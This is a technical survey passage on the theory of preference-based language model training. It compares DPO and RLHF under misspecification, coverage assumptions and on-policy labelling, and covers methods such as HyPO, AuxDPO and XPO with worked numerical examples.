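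### Why the fast rates do not contradict the impossibility theorem

In the two impossible problems, D never appears in the data, so unilateral coverage fails if D is a permitted response. The KL-regularized game excludes D, because a rival that ever responded with D would incur an infinite penalty. Only A and B remain, and they tie, so π_ref is the equilibrium and a learner can find it without any data. The regularized gap of π_ref is 0 in both problems, while its unregularized gap is 1.

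The same distinction explains why a result by Wu and colleagues does not contradict Theorem 7.1, though it might seem to. They prove a 1/ε sample requirement for general preferences under what they call single-policy coverage. They too restrict policies to the support of π_ref and measure the regularized gap. The e^η limit on density ratios, which they also use in their result for rewards, then ensures that the data cover the relevant policies.

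A small regularized gap gives only a weak guarantee against strong rivals whose responses are rare under π_ref. If payoffs are measured by the margin ℓ and the regularized gap is ε, then by the definition of the game, any rival π′ has a margin over π̂ of at most ε + β·KL(π′‖π_ref). For a rival that always gives the same response, one with probability 10^−6 under π_ref, the second term is 1.38 at β = 0.1. No margin can exceed 1, so the bound does not rule out this rival winning every comparison.

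Lowering β strengthens the guarantee against such rivals, but it also raises the η³ factor in the bound by Zhang and colleagues. If coverage stays fixed, the best compromise is β of order n^(−1/4), and the unregularized gap shrinks at that rate too. The pessimistic bound by Ye and colleagues has no factor of η, so β and the gap can both shrink like 1/√n. The pessimistic method therefore has the better proven rate for the unregularized goal, but nobody can run it on a language model.

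## Errors that more data cannot remove

A learner can fail if the class of policies or rewards it searches does not contain the correct one, even when a reward function explains every label. Statisticians call this misspecification, and nearly every guarantee so far excludes it by assuming realizability. DPO is normally misspecified because a network cannot set the probability of every possible response independently.

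The resulting approximation error remains even with unlimited data. Coverage error, by contrast, arises when the data contain too little information about the responses a policy gives, and it shrinks as preference pairs accumulate, provided the coverage coefficient is finite.

### DPO as a projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study DPO with unlimited data and exact optimization. They assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. Apart from a constant, the DPO loss is then

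∑ n(a, b)·KL(true win rate of a over b ‖ predicted win rate),

where n(a, b) is the number of times the data compare a with b. DPO minimizes this sum over the implicit rewards that its policies can express. If one of them matches every win rate, the sum is zero there and the counts do not matter. Otherwise DPO has to accept errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and the counts determine which.

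Their example has one prompt, a uniform π_ref, and three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Its implicit rewards are therefore βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant. Matching the true reward gap between the first and third responses requires βθ = 1, but matching the gap between the second and third requires βθ = −2, and matching the gap between the first and second requires βθ = −0.5.

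Suppose that of every 60 pairs, 50 compare the first response with the third, 5 compare the first with the second, and 5 compare the second with the third. DPO then converges to βθ = 0.40. The table compares the resulting policy with several others at β = 1.

| Policy | θ | Response probabilities | Expected reward | J_β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, unequal counts | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
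| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| RLHF | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

With unequal counts, DPO makes the best response less likely than before training. Under its implicit reward, this response would win 31% of comparisons with the first response and 40% with the third, although annotators prefer it in 73% and 88% of them, respectively. The loss here has only one minimizer, whereas the earlier counterexamples relied on the loss having many, only some of them bad. π_ref also gives each response a probability of one third.

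RLHF avoids the problem because it fits a separate reward to each response and then searches for the best θ. The resulting policy cannot have a lower J_β than π_ref, because π_ref is one of the available policies.

The best policy of any kind has a J_β of 1.31, so restricting the class to one parameter lowers the best achievable value by about 0.15. DPO loses another 0.31 because it does not choose the best policy in the class. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) draws the same distinction for its estimators. Without realizability, each method should approach its own best fit to the data, but guaranteeing that this fit is close to the best policy in the class requires an extra condition.

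If the other two kinds of pair are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of the first and third responses exceed about 65% of the data. Sampling both responses from this π_ref would produce all three kinds equally often, so it could not cause this imbalance. When pairs come from π_ref, reward gaps are small, and β is large, DPO and RLHF have the same target even under misspecification, namely the policy whose implicit reward is closest to r* in mean square under π_ref, up to a constant for each prompt. The dependence on pair counts is therefore most worrying for data from other sources, such as collections of responses from many models.

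### Adding variables that the policy lacks

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modified loss that adds an adjustable number δ(x, a) to the implicit reward of each response during training. This lets the model fit preferences that its policies cannot represent. Without a restriction, δ could fit all the labels and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore requires the average of δ(x, a)·∇log π_ref(a|x) over responses from π_ref to be zero. For large β, adding such a δ to the reward does not change which policy in the class is best.

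In the example, the restriction requires the first two responses to have the same δ. The gap between them must then come from θ alone, which gives βθ = −0.5. Setting δ to 1.5 for both and 0 for the third response accounts for the other gaps. The counts no longer matter, because the model can match every win rate exactly. At β = 1, the resulting policy has an expected reward of 1.20 and a J_β of 1.12.

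The AuxDPO paper proves in Proposition 9 that, for large enough β, the minimizer of the AuxDPO loss with unlimited data is as close as desired to the best policy in the class. The proof uses the fact that θ and δ together can represent any reward, so the loss reaches its minimum only when all win rates match. The data must still compare enough pairs, because if annotators compared only the first and third responses, every θ would fit perfectly with a suitable δ. β must also be large, since at β = 1 AuxDPO stops at θ = −0.5, while the best value is about −1.

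The practical version is further from the theorem. It has one δ for each response in the data, giving 2n unknowns, but the restriction imposes one equation for each trained parameter. With billions of parameters and a few hundred thousand pairs, the only exact solution is likely to be δ = 0, which reduces the method to ordinary DPO. The implementation therefore enforces the restriction only approximately, one batch at a time, and keeps δ away from zero.

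AuxDPO nevertheless did well in tests. Before preference training, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 25.4% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also did clearly better than DPO when only a small part of the network was trainable, as one would expect from misspecification.

### Why all-policy coverage does not prevent this

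No policy in the example can have a density ratio above 3. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that global coverage is not sufficient for DPO to reach the optimal policy. This is consistent with the theorem by Song and colleagues, because that theorem's bound, C√(2ε), also depends on ε, the mean squared error of the implicit reward on the data. Coverage limits how much this error can grow under another policy but does not reduce the error on the data. Under misspecification, ε has a positive minimum.

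An example by Shi and colleagues makes this clearer, because its pairs do come from a uniform π_ref. Two responses have reward 1 and a third has reward 0. The third's feature vector is the average of the other two, which gives the same one-parameter family of policies as before. The policy can make the third response less likely only by favoring one of the first two over the other. Annotators are indifferent between those two, so DPO keeps their probabilities equal and returns π_ref, for every β and any amount of data.

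At β = 0.1, π_ref has a J_β of 0.67. RLHF reaches 0.89 by giving one of the good responses almost every time, and the best unrestricted policy reaches 0.96. DPO falls 0.29 short of that policy. With C = 3 and ε = 0.22, the theorem's bound on the shortfall is 2.0, which is correct but too loose to be useful.

### Which class is wrong

Shi and colleagues compare the two methods under every combination of correct and misspecified classes. They measure performance by J_β and assume unlimited data and exact optimization.

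| Reward class | Policy class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contains r* | Contains π* | Both methods reach π* |
| Contains r* | Lacks π* | RLHF finds the best available policy, and DPO can be worse |
| Lacks r* | Contains π* | DPO finds π*, and RLHF can be worse |
| Lacks r* | Lacks π*, but expresses the same rewards | Both methods give the same policy |
| Lacks r* | Lacks π*, and expresses more or fewer rewards | Either method can win |

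The example for the third row restricts the reward model's features instead of the policy's. RLHF then fits a constant reward and returns π_ref, while DPO reaches the optimum of 0.96.

When the reward and policy classes are both misspecified, either RLHF or DPO can do better by luck. In one construction, the only available reward model scores the first response above the second, although they are equally good. RLHF then favors the first response, which also makes the bad third response less likely, and reaches a J_β of 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO. In another construction, DPO does better by only about 0.000005. These results prove that the methods can differ, but not that the difference is large.

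Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is more likely to be misspecified than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only has to score finished responses, whereas the optimal policy has to set the probability of each token according to the value of everything that might follow, and that value also depends on π_ref. However, developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy, and the reward model can then be the more likely of the two to be misspecified.

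Experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) agreed with the predictions. RLHF did better than DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen and the reward was exact. DPO did better when the whole policy was trainable but only the reward model's last block and output layer were. These runs used a version of DPO that collects new labels on the current policy's responses, so they test the offline results only indirectly.

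### Why a sparse reward helps RLHF

The earlier sparse-reward result, in which DPO needs more data although both classes are correct, has a related cause. The task is to produce two tokens, and the learner already knows how the second is rewarded. Fitting a reward model only requires finding the weights of the k features, out of d, that determine the first token's reward. DPO has to learn how often to choose each first token, which also depends on the expected value of the second. In this construction, that value can depend on all d features, so DPO's target is no longer sparse.

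This disadvantage is an estimation error, so it shrinks as data accumulate. For the final policies, Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF's shortfall is at most of order (k·log(d)/n)^(1/4), while DPO's is at least of order d/n. If we ignore constants and data-dependent factors, with d = 10,000 and k = 10, these bounds guarantee a smaller shortfall for RLHF only below about 48,000 pairs. The theorem also requires n to be at least of order d, so the range of sample sizes with this guarantee is fairly narrow.

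The lower bound also assumes that the learner does not know the dense part of the target in advance. In this task, a learner could calculate that part from π_ref and the known features, subtract it, and search for a sparse remainder, but ordinary DPO does not do this.

### What pessimism can and cannot do

Pessimism protects against candidate reward functions that the data have not yet ruled out. When no candidate is correct, pessimism can stop working as data accumulate. This happens in a variant of the running example where the third response has a true reward of 0.6 instead of 1.0 and the learner considers only two reward functions.

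| Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second | 49% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Third | 1% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Candidate A is never wrong by more than 0.1 and ranks the responses correctly. Candidate B wrongly ranks the third response highest. But B fits the data better, because about 96% of the pairs of different responses compare the first with the second, and B gets the gap between those two exactly right.

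Suppose a pessimistic learner keeps every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 3.7 of the best. With 1,000 pairs, B's log-likelihood exceeds A's by only about 0.4 on average, so the learner usually keeps both. Because the third response looks poor under A, the learner safely chooses the first. With 100,000 pairs, the gap is about 39, so the learner discards A and chooses the third response, whose true reward of 0.6 is below π_ref's average of 0.65.

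At that point, the error comes from having no candidate that fits all the data, not from poor coverage. About 1,000 pairs compare the third response directly with the first, and the third wins only 45% of them. Even with perfect coverage, a confidence set built from the policies' implicit rewards would shrink around DPO's wrong answer in the example by Gopalan and colleagues.

If developers knew how large the approximation error could be, they might widen the learner's confidence set to allow for it. In the two-candidate example, letting the tolerance grow by 0.001 per pair would keep A in the set and preserve the safe choice. But the worst-case estimates would then stop improving with more data, and developers rarely know how wrong their model class is.

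*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) handles misspecification similarly for contextual bandits that collect data as they learn. It assumes a limit on the best candidate's error across all contexts and actions, and its bound on the total loss includes a separate term for that error. For fixed data sets, Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, lists misspecification as an open problem. The error combines approximation, estimation and coverage, and there is not yet a sharp theory of how they trade off that comes with a practical algorithm. Enlarging the model class reduces the approximation error but adds candidates that the data must rule out.

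## What unlabelled samples from the current policy add

RLHF uses human labels only once, to fit the reward model r̂. The current policy then generates responses to the training prompts, r̂ scores each response, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring ones more likely. Since these scores depend only on r̂ and not on new human labels, the responses can't add any information about human preferences that the original labels lacked.

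Sampling makes it possible to estimate quantities that can't be calculated exactly for text. Once r̂ is fixed, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(r̂/β). Computing this policy without sampling is easy when there are three possible responses but infeasible when there are 10^47. Samples from the current policy are still enough to estimate the averages of r̂ and log(π/π_ref) over its responses, without an annotator.

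### Reverse KL is an average over the policy's own responses

Song and colleagues attribute RLHF's advantage over DPO largely to the reverse KL, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the current policy π. DPO's loss contains the same log-ratios, but only for responses in the data set, so it does not measure probability that has moved to other responses.

In principle, reweighting responses from π_ref also gives an estimate of the reverse KL, as long as π_ref gives every response positive probability. In practice, this fails when the policy moves substantial probability to responses that π_ref almost never produces. In an earlier counterexample, π_ref was (0.5, 0.5, 10^−6) and the policy (0.543, 0.362, 0.095) had a KL of 1.02. A data set of 100,000 pairs will probably not contain the third response, and the reweighted estimate is then about −0.07, although a KL can't be negative.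 A hundred samples from the policy itself would include the third response about ten times, each time with a log-ratio of 11.5.

### A bounded reward model limits the KL

Suppose r̂ always lies between −R′ and R′, and let π̂ be the policy that maximizes its average minus the KL penalty. The reference policy is also available and has a KL of zero, so π̂ must do at least as well:

E_π̂[r̂] − β·KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≥ E_π_ref[r̂].

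The two averages of r̂ differ by at most 2R′, which gives

KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

This is Lemma 4.1 of Song and colleagues, who derive it from the closed form of π̂. The argument above also covers imperfect optimization, since it requires only that π̂ score at least as well as π_ref.

The bound means that the data don't have to cover every policy. For a radius κ, let C_κ be the largest density ratio π/π_ref that any policy with KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ κ can reach. Assuming that C_κ is reasonably small is called KL-ball coverage. Theorem 4.2 sets κ = 2R′/β and assumes that r̂ matches r* to within a mean squared error of ε on responses from π_ref. Then

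J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) = O(C_κ·√ε).

The proof is the same as the one for DPO under all-policy coverage, which uses only the density ratios of π* and π̂. Both policies lie in the ball if the true reward obeys the same bound as r̂. If π_ref gives some response zero probability, the all-policy coefficient is infinite, but C_κ stays finite because every policy in the ball also gives that response zero probability.

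### How weak the restriction is

With R′ = 5 and β = 0.1, the lemma allows a KL of up to 100. A policy that always gives a response with probability e^−100 under π_ref is within this limit, and its density ratio is about 3 × 10^43.

Shrinking the ball hardly helps, because even a policy close to π_ref can give a very rare response far more often than π_ref does. If the rarest response has probability 10^−47 under π_ref, the all-policy coefficient is 10^47. A policy with a KL of 1 can give that response about 1% of the time, so C_1 is still about 10^45. Song and colleagues note that density ratios in the ball can be as large as exp(κ/π(a|x)), so they assume a small C_κ instead of deriving one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which relies on a similar condition, also warns that limiting the KL does not guarantee a bounded density ratio.

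The exact maximizer's density ratio is at most about 22,000 for R′ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, by the limit given earlier. The corresponding ball has radius 10 and allows a ratio of about 10^46 when the rarest response has probability 10^−47.

Song and colleagues conjectured that single-policy coverage is not enough for RLHF, because KL is too weak to act as pessimism. The two-prompt construction by Huang and colleagues supports this when the goal is expected reward. Given the same two candidate rewards, RLHF would return the same policy as DPO in that construction, so sampling from the current policy would not prevent the failure.

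The comparison is also uneven because Theorem 4.2 assumes bounded rewards for RLHF, while Song and colleagues make no such assumption for DPO. They argue that no natural restriction on policies would bound the implicit reward on every response. This difference matters in practice. With β = 1 and rewards clipped to a range of 1, RLHF could raise the third response in the counterexample from 1 in a million to at most 2.7 in a million, while DPO could leave it at 9.5%. But the lemma's proof does not use sampling. A DPO policy maximizes the KL-regularized objective for its own implicit reward, so if that reward met the same bound on every response, the lemma would also apply to the policy's KL. The theoretical separation therefore comes from the bound on the reward, not from sampling, which developers use to approximate the maximizer for text.

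### HyPO

Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) imposes the missing limit on DPO directly. Song and colleagues start from an ideal procedure that discards every policy with a KL above 2R′/β and minimizes the DPO loss over the rest. Nobody can filter a class of language models this way, so they replace the limit with a penalty:

minimize over π: ℓ_DPO(π) + λ·KL(π‖π_ref).

The weight λ is a tunable setting, since DPO has no reward model from which to read off R′. Each training step combines two kinds of data:

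1. Take a batch of labelled pairs and compute the gradient of the DPO loss.
2. Sample a response a from the current policy π_θ for each of a batch of prompts x, and compute s = log(π_θ(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)).
3. Holding s fixed, update the parameters by θ ← θ − α·[∇ℓ_DPO + λ·s·∇log π_θ(a|x)], averaged over the batch, where α is the learning rate.

The third step treats s as a constant because differentiating the sampled log-ratio itself would, on average, apply no penalty. The gradient of the KL is the average of s·∇log π_θ plus the average of ∇log π_θ, both over responses from π_θ. Differentiating the log-ratio would leave only the second average, which is always zero because probabilities sum to one. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested this mistake in reinforcement learning on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and training became unstable at several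 penalty strengths. To reduce noise, Song and colleagues draw two responses per prompt and subtract each one's log-ratio from the other's.

In the counterexample, the policy (0.543, 0.362, 0.095) already predicts the right win rate, so the DPO gradient is zero on average. About one sample in ten is the third response, which has s = 11.5, while s is close to zero for the other two, so the penalty lowers the third response's probability. If the policy can set every probability freely, the combined loss is lowest when that probability is about one in a million, for any positive λ. RPO's supervised term also removes this kind of excess probability, but it does so by raising the probability of responses in the data, which requires no sampling.

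Song and colleagues prove the same O(C_κ·√ε) bound for the constrained version of HyPO, so the weakness of the KL ball applies here too. They treat the penalized version as equivalent, but its minimizer solves the constrained problem with the KL limit set to the resulting policy's own KL, which need not be 2R′/β. HyPO needs no reward model or new labels, but generating text is slow. In their chat experiment, one pass through the data took 18 hours, compared with 3 for DPO.

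### If both methods fit the same class

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, question whether coverage explains RLHF's advantage. Three of them also worked on the paper by Song and colleagues. They begin with a case in which the second stage achieves nothing.

Suppose the reward class contains exactly the implicit rewards that the policies can express. RLHF's first stage and DPO then maximize the same likelihood over the same functions, so r̂ is the implicit reward of the DPO policy. The DPO policy is therefore the optimal policy under r̂ that RLHF's second stage searches for.

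The theorem by Swamy and colleagues assumes exact optimization, a unique best fit, and a policy class that contains the best DPO solution among all policies. It makes no assumption about coverage or the amount of data. Shi and colleagues removed the assumption about the policy class in their result for matching misspecified classes.

This does not contradict Theorem 4.2, because the two theorems are about different classes. When π_ref never gives the third response, any policy that gives it has an infinite implicit reward on that response. Song and colleagues exclude that reward from RLHF's class by bounding r̂, but leave the policy in DPO's class, so the classes no longer match. The coverage account also does not require sampling to create information about preferences, because the penalty uses the probabilities under π_ref, which the developer already knows.

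### A simpler object to learn

In practice, though, Swamy and colleagues found a gap even when they made the classes as similar as they could. They trained Pythia models to summarize forum posts, using the same data and starting model for the policies and the reward models. To keep the optimizer the same, they also used DPO for the second stage, training on the best and worst of 25 sampled responses per prompt, as ranked by the reward model. With GPT-4o as the judge, this had a win rate roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher than DPO on the human labels, even as they varied the amount of preference data.

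Their explanation is that judging a finished summary is simpler than writing one, and that neural networks can learn simpler functions from fewer examples. RLHF's first stage finds a simple reward, so its second stage only has to search policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches the whole policy class. They prove that RLHF is equivalent to maximum likelihood over this smaller set of policies, provided the second stage is exact and the simple reward class contains the implicit reward of the best policy in the set. RLHF's advantage over DPO should disappear with unlimited data.

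Several of their results support this. Reward models predicted held-out labels better than implicit rewards did. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several responses almost as well as policy-sized ones, which suggests that the reward is simple. Sampling on nearly three times as many prompts barely helped, so the benefit does not seem to come from having more training examples.

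They also tried to make the gap disappear by using two-word summaries, which should be about as easy to write as to judge. The second stage then improved the win rate by only about 1 point. This is weaker evidence against the coverage account than it looks, because short responses are also easier to cover. If each token multiplies the coverage coefficient by 1.04, as in an earlier example, the coefficient is 8 at their usual limit of 53 tokens and 1.2 at the 5-token limit here.

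In the other test, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the response in the same order. The second stage did not help, although the summaries had normal length. A simple coverage account does not predict this result. But the reward model has no access to the reference summary, so it can only approximate this reward, and a poor reward model would make the second stage useless under either explanation.

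Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that implicit rewards are often less accurate but dispute one version of the explanation, that a policy must learn to produce good answers before it can recognize them. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, correct answers that start at one in a billion can stay below 1 in 40,000. In their test, a model had to recognize routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than a separate reward model, but the model generated no correct routes. They attribute the usual gap in accuracy to implicit rewards relying more on a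 response's exact words, so what the model learns about one answer may not carry over to a paraphrase.

### How far the two accounts conflict

Swamy and colleagues call coverage "certainly a contributing factor" but argue that it doesn't explain the whole gap. Their best evidence is HyPO, which improves on DPO but still has a lower win rate than PPO in summarization. Song and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better, which is close to the rival explanation.

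Another of their arguments, that the gap remained when both methods used the same regularizer, is less convincing. DPO applied the regularizer to the original labelled responses, while the second stage applied it to responses sampled from a model they had trained, and according to Song and colleagues that difference is what matters.

Knowing the current policy's probabilities can also help when the reward class is misspecified. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) periodically refits the reward model to the old labels. It weights each pair by the product of π/π_ref for its two responses, so that the fit is most accurate on responses the current policy is likely to produce.

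In the previous section's example with two wrong candidate rewards, abundant data favored candidate B, which overrates the rare third response. At β = 0.1, the resulting policy gives that response 5% of the time instead of 1%. In the refit, comparisons between the first and third responses count about nine times as much, which favors the safer candidate A. But the policy based on A almost never gives the third response, so the next refit would favor B again. Ackermann and colleagues don't claim that their method always converges to the best policy. Their bound on the refitted reward's error is proportional to the largest possible weight, which for a pair can be the square of the maximum density ratio.

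## What new labels on the current policy's responses add

New human labels can correct a fitted reward model's errors, which scores from that same model can't do. In on-policy preference learning, the current model writes pairs of responses, annotators compare them, and training continues on the new labels. These labels cover responses the model now tends to give, which may be rare in the original data. Collecting them is slow and expensive, so it matters how many original labels they replace and whether a better choice of original data would have worked as well.

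### What a fixed source of pairs cannot avoid

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, compare the two approaches for linear softmax policies. These give each response a probability proportional to π_ref(a|x)·exp(θ·φ(x, a)), where φ(x, a) is a known vector of d features with norm at most 1 and θ is a vector of weights. They assume that the target π*, the policy that maximizes J_β, belongs to this class and that its weights θ* have norm at most R. The starting policy π_ref has θ = 0, so R also limits its distance from the target. Since θ* equals the reward's weights divided by β, weaker regularization (a smaller β) means a larger R.

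For a direction u in feature space, let V_π(u) be the variance of u·φ(x, a) over a policy π's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Their coverage coefficient for π is the largest value of V_π*(u)/V_π(u) over all directions u. C_*(r) is the largest coefficient of any policy whose weights lie within distance r of θ*. It equals 1 at r = 0 and never exceeds e^(2r). In the running example with β = 0.1 and a separate feature for each response, π_ref has a coefficient of about 11, and policies close to the target have coefficients close to 1.

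Theorem 2.2 shows that for any learner that sees only n labelled pairs from the starting policy, there is a problem on which the total error in its d weights is on average at least of order d√(C/n), where C = C_*(R). This lower bound is capped at a constant. In the problems used for the proof, C is of order e^R.

For R = 10 and d = 10, the proof uses a starting policy that gives one response 99.9% of the time and each of ten others about 0.012% of the time. Under every candidate target, all eleven responses are almost equally likely. The candidates differ only in whether each rare response's weight is slightly higher or lower, by an amount τ. The number of these patterns grows exponentially with d, even counting only patterns that differ from one another in many places, so identifying the right one takes an amount of information proportional to d.

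Most labelled pairs provide no information because they contain the common response twice. Out of a million pairs, only about 250 contain any particular rare response. If q is the total probability of the rare responses and τ is the size of the shift in each weight, one pair provides at most about qτ² of information on average. When the total from n pairs, nqτ², is well below d, Fano's inequality implies that any learner picks the wrong pattern of shifts at least half the time. Shifts of about √(d/(nq)) in each weight therefore go undetected, and summing them over the d weights gives the bound.

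The difficulty comes from which model generated the responses, not from labelling having stopped before training. Kim and colleagues note that if a different model had generated them, that model's coverage of the target would replace C.

### How the error shrinks from round to round

On-policy DPO repeats three steps:

1. Sample n prompts and two responses to each from the current policy π_k.
2. Ask annotators to label the pairs.
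3. Fit the next policy π_{k+1} by minimizing the DPO loss on the new batch alone, with the original π_ref still in the loss.

Suppose the weights of π_k are within r_k of θ*. The fit in step 3 predicts win rates accurately on pairs from π_k, which means that its weights are accurate in directions that vary under π_k. Since π_k lies within r_k of the target, its coverage coefficient is at most C_*(r_k), and this limits the error in all directions that vary under π*. For β = 1/R, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on d, the new radius satisfies

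r_{k+1}² = R²·C_*(r_k)/n.

A smaller radius means better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. The table shows this recursion for R = 10 and C_*(r) = e^r. Each batch has 88,000 pairs, or 4C, because the theorem requires the first round to reduce the radius to R/2.

| Round | Radius before | Coverage coefficient | Radius after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 22,000 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 148 | 0.41 |
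| 3 | 0.41 | 1.5 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.041 | 1.04 | 0.034 |

If all 352,000 pairs had come from the starting policy, a single fit to them would have a radius of 2.5 by the same formula.

The convergence theorem guarantees that the error contracts geometrically until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. After K rounds, the squared distance from θ* is at most of order max(R²/n, R²q^(2K)), where q is now a contraction factor below 1. Reaching a distance of ε then takes a number of pairs of order

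- C/ε² or more for any learner that uses only the starting policy's pairs
- max(R²/ε², C·log(R/ε)) for on-policy DPO.

For R = 10, C = e^10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, these are about 2.2 million and 100,000. (The proof of the lower bound sets β = 1, while the on-policy result sets β = 1/R. With β = 1/R in both, each label reveals less about the weights, and the same proof would give R²C/ε², or about 220 million pairs.)

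Kim and colleagues describe this separation as exponential because the factor multiplying C falls from 1/ε² to log(R/ε). But the on-policy total still contains R²/ε², so for very small ε both totals grow as 1/ε². Under the published bounds, the saving therefore levels off at a factor of C/R², or about 220 in this example.

The 1/ε² rate here is consistent with the 1/ε rates for KL-regularized objectives, because the shortfall in J_β equals β·KL(π̂‖π*) and this KL divergence is at most the squared distance between the weights. At β = 0.1, if that distance is 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.001.

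Equal batches waste labels because some rounds need far fewer than others. By the recursion above, halving the radius takes 88,000 pairs at a radius of 10, about 740 at a radius of 2 and 44,000 at a radius of 0.1. Early batches have to be large because coverage is poor, and late batches have to be large because the remaining error is small. If C_*(r) grows fast enough with r, a large first batch, a series of shrinking batches and a large final batch reach the same accuracy. The total is then of the same order as the first and last batches combined.

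Step 3 keeps the original π_ref because, if each round used the previous policy as its reference, every exact fit would multiply the probabilities by exp(r*/β) again. In the running example with β = 0.1, the rare third response should end up with a probability of 12%, but five such rounds would raise it to 99.8%.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

With on-policy sampling, the first batch must still be of order C, but poor coverage doesn't add to the number of pairs needed again at every level of accuracy. The theorem is useful for showing how the requirement scales, but its explicit constants are too large for planning a labelling budget. For R = 10, d = 10, β = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, with the target's variance as high as the theory allows, the one-step bound requires about nine trillion pairs to guarantee a radius of 5.

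The theorem also requires every feature direction to have variance of at least λ under the target, and the batch size grows like 1/λ. When a target nearly always gives the same response, on-policy pairs nearly always contain that response twice. With two possible responses, a target that gives one of them 99.9% of the time has 1/250 the variance of an even split.

The labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward. If another model supplies the labels, training converges to that model's preferences instead. Kim and colleagues prove a similar theorem for training on exact reward-model scores. With these scores, the error shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n because they contain no random label noise. However, the error can't be guaranteed to fall below the reward model's own error.

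Realizability also matters, although when it fails, new labels can sometimes bring the policy closer to the best available one. In the earlier one-parameter example by Gopalan and colleagues, DPO with β = 1 and equal pair counts stopped at θ = −0.43, while the best value was about −1. Repeated rounds of on-policy DPO with unlimited labels would move θ to about −0.87 and bring J_β within 0.002 of the best available, because comparisons involving the best response become more common as the policy improves. In the example by Shi and colleagues, DPO never leaves π_ref, so every round repeats the first and on-policy labels don't change the result.

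### When the starting policy almost never gives a good response

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, show how badly on-policy sampling can do from a poor start. They analyse online DPO, which samples both responses from the current policy and refits to all the labels collected so far. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a two-response problem where, with constant probability, every policy produced in the first ½·e^(1/(8β)) rounds has a J_β at least 1/8 below the best possible. That is 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 and 36 billion at β = 0.005.

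Suppose β = 0.01, one response has reward 1 and probability e^(−50) under π_ref, and the other has reward 0. A policy that always gives the good response has a KL of 50 from π_ref, so its J_β is 0.5, compared with almost 0 for π_ref. But only about one pair in 10^21 contains the good response. Until one appears, the labels can't show which response is better, and if training leaves the policy at π_ref, new pairs are just as uninformative. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, because the learner discovers a response only if it happens to sample it. PPO and offline DPO fail for the same reason.

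Their own method, XPO, changes two things. It samples one response from the current policy and the other from π_ref, and it adds a term to the DPO loss:

α·∑ log π(b_i|x_i),

where the b_i are the responses sampled from π_ref. Minimizing this term lowers the probability of responses that π_ref typically gives, unless the labels show that they are good. Its sign is the opposite of the supervised term in RPO. In the two-response example, the DPO loss is flat before any informative pair arrives, so the new term alone moves the policy towards the unseen response. Labels then show whether it is worth keeping.

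The number of labels XPO needs is proportional to C_cov/ε², where ε is now the shortfall in J_β and C_cov is the coverability of the policy class. Coverability is the largest density ratio of any policy in the class to a single data source, when that source is chosen to make the largest ratio as small as possible. With two possible responses, it is at most 2 however poor π_ref is, because the source can give each response half the time. For text, it can be as large as the number of possible responses unless the policy class is restricted. The guarantee also assumes that log(π/π_ref) is bounded and that XPO exactly minimizes a loss that is no longer convex.

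### Few labels can still require many samples

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) distinguishes the amount of feedback an algorithm needs from the number of responses it must generate. It proves that, in the worst case, every algorithm in its framework must either generate at least about min(C_max, e^(1/(2β))) responses or request feedback on a constant fraction of all possible responses. Here C_max is the maximum density ratio of π* to π_ref. The result assumes that the number of features is at least of order 1/β³. At β = 0.05, the exponential term is about 22,000.

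Kim and colleagues cite this theorem as evidence that any learner starting from π_ref needs about C samples, which is true of generated responses but not of labels. SpannerSampling, the algorithm that Foster and colleagues propose, generates many pairs from π_ref but requests a label only when the difference between the two responses' features points in a direction that earlier labels have not covered. It then explores with policies fitted to those labels, ignoring reward estimates in directions that remain uncovered.

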